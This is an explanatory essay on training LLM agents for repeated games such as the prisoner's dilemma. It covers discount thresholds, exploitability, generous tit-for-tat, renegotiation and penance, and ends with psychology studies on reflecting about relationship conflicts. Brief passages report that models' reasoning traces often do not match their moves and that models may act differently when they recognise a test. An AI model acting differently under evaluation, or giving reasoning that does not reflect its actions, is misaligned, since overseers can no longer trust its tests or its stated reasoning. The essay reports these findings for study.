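# Training AI agents to reason about the future without making them exploitable

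## What does it mean to train an agent to look ahead?

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that carries out multi-step tasks such as buying things, making bookings and negotiating. When two agents deal with each other repeatedly, one broken promise can set off retaliation that leaves both worse off. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in four repeated games and found that cooperation decayed in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations when agents could see more of the past. It also tried to remedy this by training a model on examples of reasoning about future payoffs. Such training might give an agent foresight or only a habit of being nice, and the difference matters to whoever the agent is bargaining for.

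Suppose a purchasing agent has dealt with one supplier for fifty weekly rounds. Each week the agent either pays in full up front or holds money back, and the supplier ships either the goods it promised or something cheaper. The supplier has shipped the promised goods in every round except the twelfth. Three different agents see this record, and each must choose a move for round fifty-one.

After one bad delivery in fifty, a grudge-holding agent withholds payment, and will still be withholding it in round five hundred. A far-sighted agent pays, because one bad delivery doesn't justify spoiling a relationship with many profitable weeks left. A gullible agent also pays, but it would pay no matter how many deliveries were bad.

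Nobody could tell the far-sighted agent from the gullible one on this record. Suppose instead that the supplier also cheated in rounds 42, 44, 46, 48 and 50. The far-sighted agent now holds the money back because it expects more cheating over the next few weeks, while the gullible agent pays again.

### The game underneath

The weekly exchange is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried out on two colleagues in 1950. Each player either cooperates or defects. The standard labels for the payoffs are T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. Papers commonly set these to 5, 3, 1 and 0, in that order.

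| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each | agent 0, supplier 5 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 5, supplier 0 | 1 each |

If the supplier cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the supplier defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The agent gets more by defecting either way, but if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. A social dilemma is any game in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

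Repetition changes the sums, because a move today can affect the partner's move tomorrow. Four strategies for the repeated game come up constantly. Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore the partner. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, and never cooperates again. (In a popular teaching game on the reading list of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of a course by a charity that funds research in this area, the characters include a Cooperator, a Copycat and a Grudger.)

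Here is what each strategy would earn the purchasing agent over fifty rounds against two different suppliers.

| Agent's strategy | Supplier plays tit-for-tat but slips once, in round 12 | Supplier cooperates for 11 rounds, then always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 147 | 33 |
| Tit-for-tat | 128 | 71 |
| Grim trigger | 75 | 71 |
| Always-defect | 54 | 94 |

Always-cooperate loses three points against the supplier that slipped, then carries on as before. Tit-for-tat does worse because the agent punishes the slip in round thirteen, the supplier retaliates in round fourteen, and the two keep alternating between 5 and 0 points, an average of 2.5 a round. Under grim trigger, one bad delivery leads to 37 rounds of mutual defection. The ranking nearly reverses with the other supplier. Always-defect scores highest there because that supplier doesn't react to anything the agent does,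 so cooperating gains the agent nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that no strategy is best against everyone. Tit-for-tat won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but it came fourteenth of fifty in a close replica some twenty-five years later. Axelrod credited its success partly to forgiveness, because a rule that never forgives can't return to the reward payoff for mutual cooperation once its partner has defected.

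### Grievance and evidence

The agent can count the bad delivery in round twelve against the supplier for two reasons. The delivery may be evidence of bad faith, and therefore evidence that future exploitation is more likely. Or it may be a grievance, a past wrong that the agent keeps holding against the supplier beyond what it implies about the supplier's future conduct.

A small calculation shows how one bad delivery can become part of a pattern. Suppose an honest supplier botches one delivery in fifty by accident, an opportunist cheats on one in four, and the agent starts with even odds on which it has. A bad delivery multiplies the odds of "opportunist" by 12.5 (0.25 divided by 0.02). Each good delivery multiplies them by about 0.77 (0.75 divided by 0.98), so ten good deliveries cancel the bad one. By round fifty-one there have been thirty-eight good deliveries since round twelve, so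 an agent that still withholds payment because of that round is acting on a grievance. But if the five later defections replace five of those good deliveries, the odds over the whole record come to about thirty to one in favour of the opportunist.

An agent can drop the grievance at no cost. If it drops the evidence, it will pay the opportunist every week.

Grudges can reasonably be defended as deterrence, since a partner who knows that one defection ends the relationship has good reason never to defect. But deterrence concerns the partner's future moves, so a far-sighted agent can use it without holding a grudge. It punishes a defection promptly, so that the partner gains nothing by cheating, and then stops. Continuing to punish thirty-eight rounds later makes sense only if someone else is watching. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*,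 a call for research proposals, accordingly treats punitiveness as a trait that can promote cooperation or conflict depending on the context.

The calculation also has a weakness, because it covers only the kinds of supplier the agent thought to consider. A supplier that behaves perfectly for months in order to cheat on a single enormous order would go undetected.

### Preference, reasoning and policy

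An agent can be "future-focused" in what it wants, how it reasons or what it does, and training that changes one of these doesn't necessarily change the others.

Looking ahead, as a preference, means having a high discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each round until it arrives. With a factor of 0.9, three points due in ten rounds are worth about 1.05 today; with 0.99, they are worth about 2.7. A fixed chance that the game continues after each round has the same mathematical effect. A patient agent can gain by cooperating with a partner that reciprocates. But against a supplier that always defects, cooperating loses the agent a point every round and brings nothing later, however much it values future payoffs. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

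Liu and colleagues found that stating a preference in the prompt does little to determine how an agent behaves. They told every agent that another round would follow with 99% probability and that the goal was to maximise total payoff in the long run. In a two-player trust game where agents could see eighty past rounds, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated in 98% of its moves and Llama-4-Scout-17B in 2%.

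Future focus, as a style of reasoning, appears in the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards a decision. Liu and colleagues measured it by counting words. They classed "future", "long-term", "signal" and "forgive" as forward-looking, and "risk", "exploit", "pattern" and "protect myself" as history-following. This measure confuses foresight with friendliness. "If I pay now, he will exploit me again next week" is a prediction about the future, but it counts as history-following. When the researchers selected traces for strongly forward-looking content, 98% ended in cooperation. Foresight may have favoured cooperation in the game they used, but a measure that scores cooperative talk as foresight would raise that figure even if it hadn't.

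Models' reasoning traces also don't always match their moves. Some models kept cooperating even though up to about 90% of their traces mentioned defection. In the trust game with eighty visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when prompted for a bare answer, with no written look-ahead, but 7% of the time when it had to reason first.

A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history, including histories that never came up in training. An agent can follow a policy such as always-cooperate without valuing the future or reasoning about it. The partner interacts with the agent's policy, so exploitability depends on that policy.

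### How the training works

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on narrower material. A model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each next word is. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example texts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own moves and receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring moves more likely. Supervised training on examples of far-sighted reasoning therefore teaches the model to imitate them, whether or not the moves they contain would work against a new partner. Reinforcement learning favors moves that score well, but only against the partners the model met in training.

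Both kinds of training can use a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes while the original model stays fixed. The adapter multiplies two thin grids of numbers, *B* and *A*, and adds the product to a large grid *W* in the model, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds nearly 17 million numbers. At width 16, which Liu and colleagues used, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

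Small adapters make it easy to keep many versions of an agent. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used this in self-play, where all the players are copies of the same model. An agent that practises only against the latest version of itself can end up playing badly against other opponents, so they also trained their agent against stored earlier versions.

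Self-play is also common in testing, but it hides an agent's strategy, which is what testers most want to know. Two always-cooperate agents each earn 3 points a round. Two tit-for-tat agents or two grim-trigger agents earn the same as long as neither defects by mistake, so a perfect score can't be used to tell which strategy the agents are using.

Looking ahead can also create distrust without good reason. Liu and colleagues include a trace from round 256 of a trust game, in which the model Gemma-3-12B decides to keep defecting "given the opponent's unwavering behavior". The opponent was another copy of Gemma-3-12B, which had the same record and quite possibly reasoned the same way.

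### Exploitability

Exploitability is how far a partner trying to take advantage of an agent can push the agent's payoff below its security value. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) defines the security value as the minimum an agent can guarantee itself through defensive play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the security value is 1 per round, because a player who defects never gets less.

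Always-cooperate can score 0 every round, so its exploitability is 1 point per round. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger can fall short by at most 1 point over the whole game. A partner can cheat tit-for-tat a second time only by first cooperating while the agent is punishing, which gives the agent 5 points.

Always-defect has an exploitability of zero, so low exploitability can't be the only aim. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) argues more generally that maximizing the worst-case payoff leads to "exceedingly conservative play". Its alternative assumes that opponents are rational with a specified probability and might otherwise do anything.

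Other researchers measure the exploiter's gain instead of the victim's loss. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark adapted from the board game Diplomacy, estimates how much specially built exploiter agents gain by departing from what everyone else is doing. The language-model agents it tested, now several generations old, failed to deter the exploiters. The two measures can give different results. For example, an agent might tolerate one defection in every three rounds and retaliate permanently against anything more. A partner who defects exactly that often averages about 3.7 a round, while the agent averages 2. The agent still does comfortably better than its security value, so the first measure shows no exploitation, but the second shows that the partner gains about 0.7 a round over mutual cooperation.

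Piche and colleagues call an agent robust if it stops cooperating when it sees evidence that the other side is uncooperative. This definition rules out agents that always cooperate, but it doesn't specify how much evidence should be enough.

### Dispositions

A disposition is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, across situations unlike the ones in training. Dispositions are hard to establish, and we can't simply ask the model about them. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) warns that the traits models claim on questionnaires may not carry over to their behaviour. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reaches the more sceptical conclusion stated in its title.

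There is some evidence that models have tendencies that persist across prompts. *EigenBench* (2025) tested five models with five personas each, from "utilitarian" to "corporate", and scored the values they displayed. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. However, the study did not test how models act in repeated games.

Games have their own problems as tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* points out that the classic dilemmas probably appear in models' training data, that small changes in framing can alter the results, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. An agent may also cooperate because it lacks the strategic skill to see what it would gain by defecting. Piche and colleagues addressed some of these problems by removing the game's name and relabelling the moves A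 and B.

Even in an unfamiliar game, two systems with different dispositions can behave identically throughout an evaluation. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes comparing the original system with a control that behaves the same way during evaluation but was produced differently, for instance by a prompt instead of training. For the purchasing agent, a suitable control would be a copy of the untrained model with a one-line instruction to cooperate. Both would pay the supplier that slipped once, in round twelve, so the next test should use the supplier that cheated in five of the last nine rounds, where their behavior might differ.

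## When should an agent that values the future stop cooperating?

An agent that values the future should stop cooperating when cooperation no longer improves what its partner will do. The purchasing agent should therefore weigh what it saves by holding money back this week against what the supplier's reaction will cost it later. This comparison is simplest if neither side ever makes a mistake.

### The threshold

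Suppose the agent and the supplier both play grim trigger, so that one defection ends cooperation for good, and write δ for the discount factor. A player that cooperates forever earns R in every round. That stream is worth R/(1 − δ) today, because 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − δ). A player that defects now earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays at least as well when

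R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. At 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4.

Tit-for-tat is a milder threat, so it takes more patience to be deterred by it. A player facing tit-for-tat could defect forever, which pays only if its discount factor is below 0.5, as before. But it could also defect once and then make up. That earns T now and S in the next round, where steady cooperation would have earned R twice, and after those two rounds everything is as it was. The trick doesn't pay if T + δS ≤ R + δR, which means

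δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

or 2/3 with these payoffs. A supplier with a discount factor of 0.6 would deal honestly with a grim-trigger agent and cheat a tit-for-tat agent.

Each threshold applies to the discount factor of the player tempted to cheat. Training the agent to value later payoffs can therefore satisfy the condition for the agent, but not for the supplier. If the supplier thinks it has a 50% chance of losing the contract each week, its effective discount factor is at most 0.5, and tit-for-tat won't keep it honest however patient the agent is.

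The formula for grim trigger also leaves out S, because it assumes that the partner starts by cooperating. It therefore ignores the loss from trusting a cheat. *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo) includes that loss and finds that cooperation is often implausible at discount factors where it is technically an equilibrium. The paper uses risk dominance, which in a simple case means comparing how well two strategies do when the partner is equally likely to play either. Against an even mix of grim-trigger players and always-defectors, grim trigger beats always-defect only if δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S), which is 0.6 here. More patient agents need less trust. At δ = 0.9, a 6% chance of meeting a grim-trigger player is enough to make a cooperative first move worthwhile.

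### What patience leaves open

Above the threshold, cooperation can last, but so can many other arrangements. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, any average payoffs the game can produce can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than its security value. In one version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for any fraction between zero and one there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in exactly that fraction of rounds.

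Some of these equilibria are bad deals for the agent. Suppose the supplier announces that it will ship poor goods every other week, that it expects full payment every week, and that a single missed payment will end cooperation for good. If the agent accepts these terms, it averages 1.5 points a week and the supplier averages 4. At a discount factor of 0.9, accepting is worth about 14 points to the agent at the start of a week with poor goods, and refusing is worth 10. An agent that believes the threat and looks ahead correctly will therefore accept. Foresight keeps the agent above its security value of 1 point a week, but bargaining determines how the two divide the gains beyond that, and a more patient agent can be easier to exploit.

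Both thresholds also assume that defecting changes how the partner plays later. An always-defector plays the same way regardless, so the best reply is to defect, whatever the discount factor. Modica (2025) explains more generally in lecture notes that if a partner's future play doesn't depend on what a player does today, the player's best move is the one that would be best in a single round.

The same logic applies to a supplier that always cooperates. A far-sighted agent that cared only about its own payoff would cheat that supplier every week. An agent that doesn't cheat may be behaving as its developers hoped, but its restraint comes from something other than foresight about its payoffs.

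Here is what three strategies earn over ten rounds, without discounting.

| Agent's strategy | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | agent 0, partner 50 | 30 each |
| Tit-for-tat | agent 9, partner 14 | 30 each |
| Always-defect | 10 each | agent 14, partner 9 |

Compared with always-defect, tit-for-tat loses one point finding out that its partner always defects, but gains 16 if the partner reciprocates. Always-cooperate does as well with a reciprocator, but it lets a defector earn 50 points, 20 more than an honest partner earns. An agent that always cooperates therefore gives every supplier that learns about it a reason to cheat.

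In a ten-round game, an agent that knows round ten is the last should defect in that round, because its partner will have no later round in which to respond. Against tit-for-tat, defecting only in round ten earns the agent 32 instead of 30. If both players reason this way, their choices in round nine can't affect round ten, so they should defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning extends back to round one. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* notes that this argument needs a last period to start from, so it fails in a game without one. An agent that keeps cooperating in an announced final round isn't doing it for later payoffs in that game, so final rounds are an easy place to look for habitual cooperation.

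### The price of forgiveness

Suppose cooperation has collapsed, and the agent and the supplier have been defecting on each other for weeks. The supplier may be playing tit-for-tat, copying the agent's moves, and would cooperate again if the agent did. Or it may always defect, whatever the agent does. At a discount factor of 0.9, continued mutual defection is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points to the agent.

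The agent could cooperate for two rounds as a test. A tit-for-tat supplier defects in the first round, because it is copying the agent's last defection, and cooperates from the second onwards. The agent gets 0 in the first round and 3 in every later one, which is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 points, 17 more than if it kept defecting. If the supplier always defects, the agent gets 0 in both rounds and then goes back to defecting. It loses 1 point for the first round and 0.9 for the second, or 1.9 in total.

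If *p* is the chance that the supplier is playing tit-for-tat, the test has a positive expected value when 17*p* > 1.9(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 10%. An agent that is nearly 90% sure it is dealing with a cheat should therefore still try again once.

An agent that starts cooperating again and never gives up gains the same 17 points from a tit-for-tat supplier. But it loses the full 10 points to an always-defector, so cooperating again is worthwhile only if the chance that the supplier is acting in good faith is above 10/27, or about 37%. Here is how the two break-even points change with the discount factor.

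| Discount factor | Two-round test pays above | Never giving up pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 34% |

The right-hand column equals 1/(3δ), so it never falls below one third. Patience magnifies the gain from restoring cooperation and the loss from endless exploitation equally, while the loss from a test stays below two points. Valuing the future more is therefore a very good reason to test a doubtful partner, but a poor reason to keep cooperating with one that has failed the test.

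As a less risky test, the agent could cooperate once, defect in the next round and watch what the supplier does. This risks only 1 point and raises the agent's expected score if the chance of good faith is above about 6%, but it cheats a tit-for-tat supplier in the same round that supplier returns to cooperating. A partner with a longer memory than tit-for-tat might not return to cooperating a second time.

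Simulations give similar results. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) tested a forgiving strategy against grim trigger in a version of the game where players take turns and sometimes make mistakes. Forgiveness did well in general, but not when cooperation was worth too little or when exploiters already dominated the population. Both exceptions follow from the calculations above. If mutual cooperation were worth 2 a round instead of 3, the break-even for the two-round test would rise from 10% to 19%. And when nearly every partner is an exploiter, the chance that a partner is acting in good faith starts below the break-even.

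### When partners make mistakes

So far the players have always done what they intended. A single slip starts a feud between two tit-for-tat players, who then average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second slip may end the feud or turn it into mutual defection, and a third may restart the feud. Over a long game, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes, so the average falls to (R + P + S + T)/4, or 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

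The rarity of slips doesn't affect that average, because fewer slips lengthen the good spells and the feuds in the same proportion. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, accordingly found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Grim trigger, which never recovers from a slip, does even worse.

Molander's remedy was to let some defections go. After a defection, the agent cooperates anyway with probability *g*, and otherwise retaliates. More generosity ends feuds sooner, but too much invites cheating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his upper limit as

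g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Each term rules out one way of cheating. A supplier that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains T − R, but loses R − S in the next round if the agent retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − *g*. It doesn't come out ahead as long as *g* is at most 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A supplier that always defects earns T when the agent forgives and P when it doesn't, which doesn't exceed R on average as long as *g* is at most 2/4 = 1/2. Both limits must hold, so the agent can forgive at most a third of defections. (The encyclopedia's text gives 25% for these payoffs, but its formula gives a third.) The strategy is now called generous tit-for-tat, after work that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992.

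The formula gives the next round the same weight as this one. With discounting, its first term becomes 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)), where δ is the supplier's discount factor. The agent can then forgive about 26% of the supplier's defections if δ is 0.9, and none if δ is 2/3. The limit on forgiveness therefore depends on how much the supplier values the future, and making the agent more patient doesn't raise it.

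Molander concludes in his abstract that generosity need not expose a player to "the risk of exploitation by the other party". This is true in the sense that the other party gains nothing by exploiting a generous player. An always-defector averages about 2.3 points a round against an agent that forgives a third of the time, compared with 3 if it cooperated. But the agent averages only 0.67 points a round against that defector, a third of a point below its security value. Over ten rounds, the agent can expect 6 points and the defector 26, whereas plain tit-for-tat would get 9 and the defector 14. A partner that is confused, malicious or paid by a competitor may defect even though it would earn more points by cooperating.

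Generosity also works best after others have dealt with the cheats. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, generous players spread only after stern retaliators had done this. Sigmund told Discover that the retaliators then die out.

Tit-for-two-tats, another lenient rule, retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a supplier that cheats every other week never faces retaliation. The supplier averages 4 points a round and the agent 1.5. Generous tit-for-tat forgives at random, so a supplier can't time its defections to avoid retaliation.

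Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or 0. Two players using this rule recover quickly from a mistake. But against a player that always defects, the rule keeps switching back to cooperation, and *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* describes it as vulnerable to unconditional defectors. With these payoffs, the defector averages 3 a round, the same as what it would earn from mutual cooperation, while the agent averages 0.5.

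Noise remains a problem even for strategies that evolve to suit their surroundings. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) simulates populations in which new strategies arise by mutation and spread if they score well. In some games, the population stops reaching the best joint payoff once every strategy has a roughly 1% chance of making the unintended move.

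### Telling a slip from a strategy

Generous tit-for-tat is as likely to forgive a partner's hundredth defection as its first. An agent that keeps a record of its partner's moves can do better, because it can use the record to estimate what kind of partner it has.

Suppose one supplier in ten is an exploiter that defects in half of all rounds. The other nine mean to cooperate, but one in ten of their deliveries goes wrong. After a single bad delivery, the probability that the agent is dealing with an exploiter is

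(0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.05/0.14,

or about 36%. The bad delivery is five times as likely to come from an exploiter as from any one honest supplier, but there are nine times as many honest suppliers. Over five deliveries the probabilities spread out.

| Bad deliveries out of five | Probability of an exploiter |
|---|---|
| 0 | under 1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 97% |

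The jump in probability between two and three bad deliveries depends heavily on how common exploiters are assumed to be. If only one supplier in a hundred were an exploiter, a supplier with three bad deliveries out of five would have a 28% probability of being one.

At 81%, whether the agent should cooperate again depends on how much it stands to lose by forgiving. It loses more by trusting this exploiter than by trusting an always-defector, because defecting against this exploiter earns 3 a round on average and cooperating earns 1.5. Suppose the agent has stopped cooperating and is deciding whether to try again, with a discount factor of 0.9 and an honest supplier that plays tit-for-tat. Ignoring the honest supplier's occasional slips, a two-round test is now worthwhile if the chance of good faith is above 14%, and unconditional cooperation is worthwhile if it is above 47%. The actual chance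 is 19%, so one more test is just about worthwhile and unconditional cooperation clearly isn't.

This calculation counts the supplier's defections but doesn't account for what came before them. When two honest tit-for-tat players are locked in retaliation, each defects every second round, the same rate as the exploiter. In five such rounds, an agent could count three defections and conclude with 81% confidence that an honest partner was an exploiter. The agent can distinguish them by the order of moves. After the original slip, an honest partner defects only in the round after the agent defects, while an exploiter also defects after rounds in which the agent cooperated.

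Strategies that look for this pattern have done well in computer tournaments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tournament in which each move had a 10% chance of being altered. Tit-for-tat came sixth of twenty-one, behind tit-for-two-tats and two versions of Downing, a program that estimates how much its partner responds to its moves and plays accordingly.

Omega tit-for-tat, one of the two highest scorers in the later replica of Axelrod's tournament, keeps two running counts. One rises when the players seem stuck taking turns to defect, and when it gets high enough, the program cooperates to break the cycle. The other rises when the partner's moves look random or the partner exploits it repeatedly, and when that count passes its limit, the program defects for good. Two counters and two limits are enough to give it separate responses to a feud and to bad faith. The limits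 have to suit the partners it meets, though, and its designers chose them for a tournament.

### Renegotiation and penance

An agent that has correctly identified a cheat still has to decide how long to punish it. If punishment means mutual defection, the cheat loses R − P = 2 points in each round of punishment, after gaining T − R = 2 from the original defection. With a discount factor of δ, punishment for *k* rounds deters a cheat if δ + δ² + … + δᵏ is at least 1. Two rounds are enough when δ is 0.9, three are needed when it is 0.6, and the punishment has to last forever when it is at the threshold of 0.5.

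*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studies the same idea, which it calls limited retaliation, in games where players can revise their moves until a deadline. The paper finds limited retaliation more robust than grim trigger because cooperation resumes after a mistake.

But the agent may not want to carry out even two rounds of punishment. Suppose the supplier cheats once and then proposes that they carry on as before. Punishment would earn each side 1 point a round and a fresh start would earn each 3, so both prefer the fresh start. If the supplier can predict this, the threat of punishment won't deter it. At 0.9, cheating once and then starting afresh is worth 5 + 27 = 32 points to the supplier, against 30 for honesty, and it will have the same incentive to cheat again the next week.

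In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) object to punishments that hurt both players, because after one player cheats, both would gain by agreeing to skip the punishment. The objection matters for agents trained to look ahead, since a cheat would want such an agent to think that "what matters is the future". Farrell and Maskin consider the view that the past is sunk and so should not affect behaviour. They answer that this "would rule out all threats", and with them any cooperation that depends on repetition.

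An agreement specifies what the players will do after every history, including those in which someone has cheated. Farrell and Maskin's own condition lets this depend on the history, within limits. They call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it is an equilibrium after every history and never leads to a continuation that both players would rather swap for another continuation of the same agreement. Grim trigger fails because, after a defection, both players would rather return to cooperating.

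Tit-for-tat has a related problem, in that a patient agent does better by not carrying out its threat to retaliate. If the supplier slips and the agent retaliates, the supplier retaliates in turn. With a discount factor of 0.9, the alternating payoffs that follow are worth about 26 points to the agent, while letting the slip go is worth 30. Retaliating is better for the agent only if its discount factor is below 2/3.

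Joseph Farrell initially conjectured that renegotiation would leave only mutual defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Eric van Damme disproved this in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986), showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain any of the folk theorem's outcomes with punishments that the punisher always profits from carrying out. A review of the published version, *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), calls Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong". Farrell and Maskin accepted the correction, and their 1989 reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, adds that cooperation survives at exactly the same discount factors as it would without renegotiation, which here means 0.5 or higher.

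The punishment that makes this possible is a kind of penance. After cheating, the supplier cooperates while the agent defects, and only then do both go back to cooperating. In business terms, the supplier ships a full order and accepts reduced payment for it. Here are the sums for one round of penance at a discount factor of 0.9:

- The agent gets 5 and then 3 in every later round, worth 32 points. An immediate fresh start is worth 30, so it has no reason to waive the penance.
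- The supplier gets 0 and then 3 in every later round, worth 27. If it refuses for a round, it gets 1 and still owes the penance, worth 25.3 in all, so it is better off paying up.
- Cheating and then doing penance is worth 29.3 to the supplier and honesty is worth 30, so it is better off not cheating.

One round is enough if the supplier's discount factor is at least 2/3. At 0.6 it takes two.

Penance depends on there being a way to make the offender worse off without hurting the victim. The prisoner's dilemma has one, but not every game does. Farrell and Maskin give the example of a stone-scissors-paper game in which both players get nothing if they pick the same thing. Neither player can hold the other's payoff down without holding its own down too, and no cooperation survives renegotiation. When two firms compete on price, they can share the largest possible joint profit only if each gets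 nearly a third of it. (*A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (2017) found a faulty step in the proof behind these results and repaired it, and the conditions for cooperation stand.)

The theory also assumes that both sides know who cheated. After a garbled order or a lost shipment, the agent and the supplier may each believe that the other owes the penance. Sometimes a player knows it defected by mistake, but its partner can't tell whether the defection was deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a model by Robert Sugden in which such players atone by being more cooperative in later rounds. Because the player that knows about the mistake makes amends, the victim doesn't have to work out whether the defection was deliberate.

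A fresh start may also be unavailable because the victim no longer believes the offender. *Reneging and Renegotiation* models players who distrust the promises of anyone who has cheated before, and finds that in some games their distrust allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach. Such distrust can be a prediction rather than a grievance, because a supplier that has just broken one promise is more likely to break the next.

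With penance, the agent doesn't have to judge whether the supplier is sincere. A supplier that keeps cheating and repenting alternates between 5 and 0 points. It averages 2.5 a round, less than the 3 it would have earned by being honest. The agent gets the same payoffs in the opposite order, so it also averages 2.5, well above the 1 it could guarantee itself by never trusting anyone.

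## What does thinking about the future change in people?

People who reflect on a quarrel as they expect to see it in a year write less about who was to blame. People who picture a pleasant event in their own future become somewhat more willing to wait for money. Both findings suggest that looking ahead can change how people reason. But the experiments didn't test whether looking ahead helps people distinguish a partner who slipped once from one who will cheat again.

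### A quarrel seen from next year

In *The Value of Prospective Reasoning for Close Relationships*, Huynh, Yang and Grossmann (2016) asked people to recall a recent, unresolved conflict with a romantic partner or close friend. They randomly assigned participants to write down either the thoughts they had about it "right now" or the thoughts they would have "one year from now".

*The effects of temporal orientation on reasoning over relationship conflicts* (Huynh, 2013), a master's thesis, had already reported the results for romantic partners alone. The first study used 135 American students, and the second used 131 adults aged 19 to 67 whom Huynh recruited online. Two research assistants rated each text from 1 to 3 for blame of the partner, forgiveness, and growth, meaning that the relationship had gained something from the conflict. A computer program counted the pronouns. In the table,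 *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large if the instructions had no effect.

| Effect of writing from next year's viewpoint | 135 students | 131 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Blame of partner in the text | lower (*p* = .002) | lower (*p* = .001) |
| Growth in the text | higher (*p* = .024) | higher (*p* = .001) |
| Forgiveness in the text | slightly higher (*p* = .118) | slightly higher (*p* = .108) |
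| "He" and "she" words | fewer (*p* < .001) | fewer (*p* < .001) |
| "We" words | more (*p* = .012) | no difference (*p* = .951) |
| "I" words | no clear difference (*p* = .422) | no clear difference (*p* = .241) |
| Participants' own ratings of blame | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The drop in blame was a little over half a standard deviation in each study, and the rise in forgiveness was about half as large. Neither rise is convincing alone, but two results like these would occur only about one time in forty if the instructions did nothing, so there is probably a small effect on forgiveness.

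The participants' own ratings are harder to explain. After the writing task, Huynh asked how much they had blamed their partner for the event while writing, and the two groups gave similar answers. Huynh suggests that people may not report their own reasoning accurately. That is possible, but the tasks also differed, because one group described its present thoughts and the other predicted its future ones. Someone who is furious today can honestly write "I'll have forgotten about this in a year", and a rater will find little blame in that sentence.

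The published paper added conflicts with close friends, which brought the samples to 322 students and 177 adults. It combined low blame, forgiveness and insight (seeing the conflict as constructive) into a single score. People who wrote from next year's viewpoint scored about half a standard deviation higher in both studies. But they felt no better about the relationship and were no more optimistic about it (*p* = .75 and .45).

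In its press release *Maintaining healthy relationships*, the University of Waterloo nevertheless announced that participants "reported more positivity about their relationship altogether". The paper found an indirect statistical path, in which the future viewpoint went with less focus on individuals, which went with more constructive reasoning, which went with feeling better about the relationship. The last link is a correlation and could run the other way, since people who are happy with their partners may blame them less to begin with.

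### Why distance might soften blame

Huynh's explanation comes from construal level theory, which holds that people think of things more abstractly the further away those things seem. This "psychological distance" can be in time, in space or between people. Up close, the details of a conflict bring back the irritation, but from further away people may see the relationship as a whole. Research on other kinds of distance gives this some support. In a marriage study that Huynh cites, couples practised viewing their conflicts from the perspective of a well-meaning outsider, and this protected them from the usual decline in marital satisfaction.

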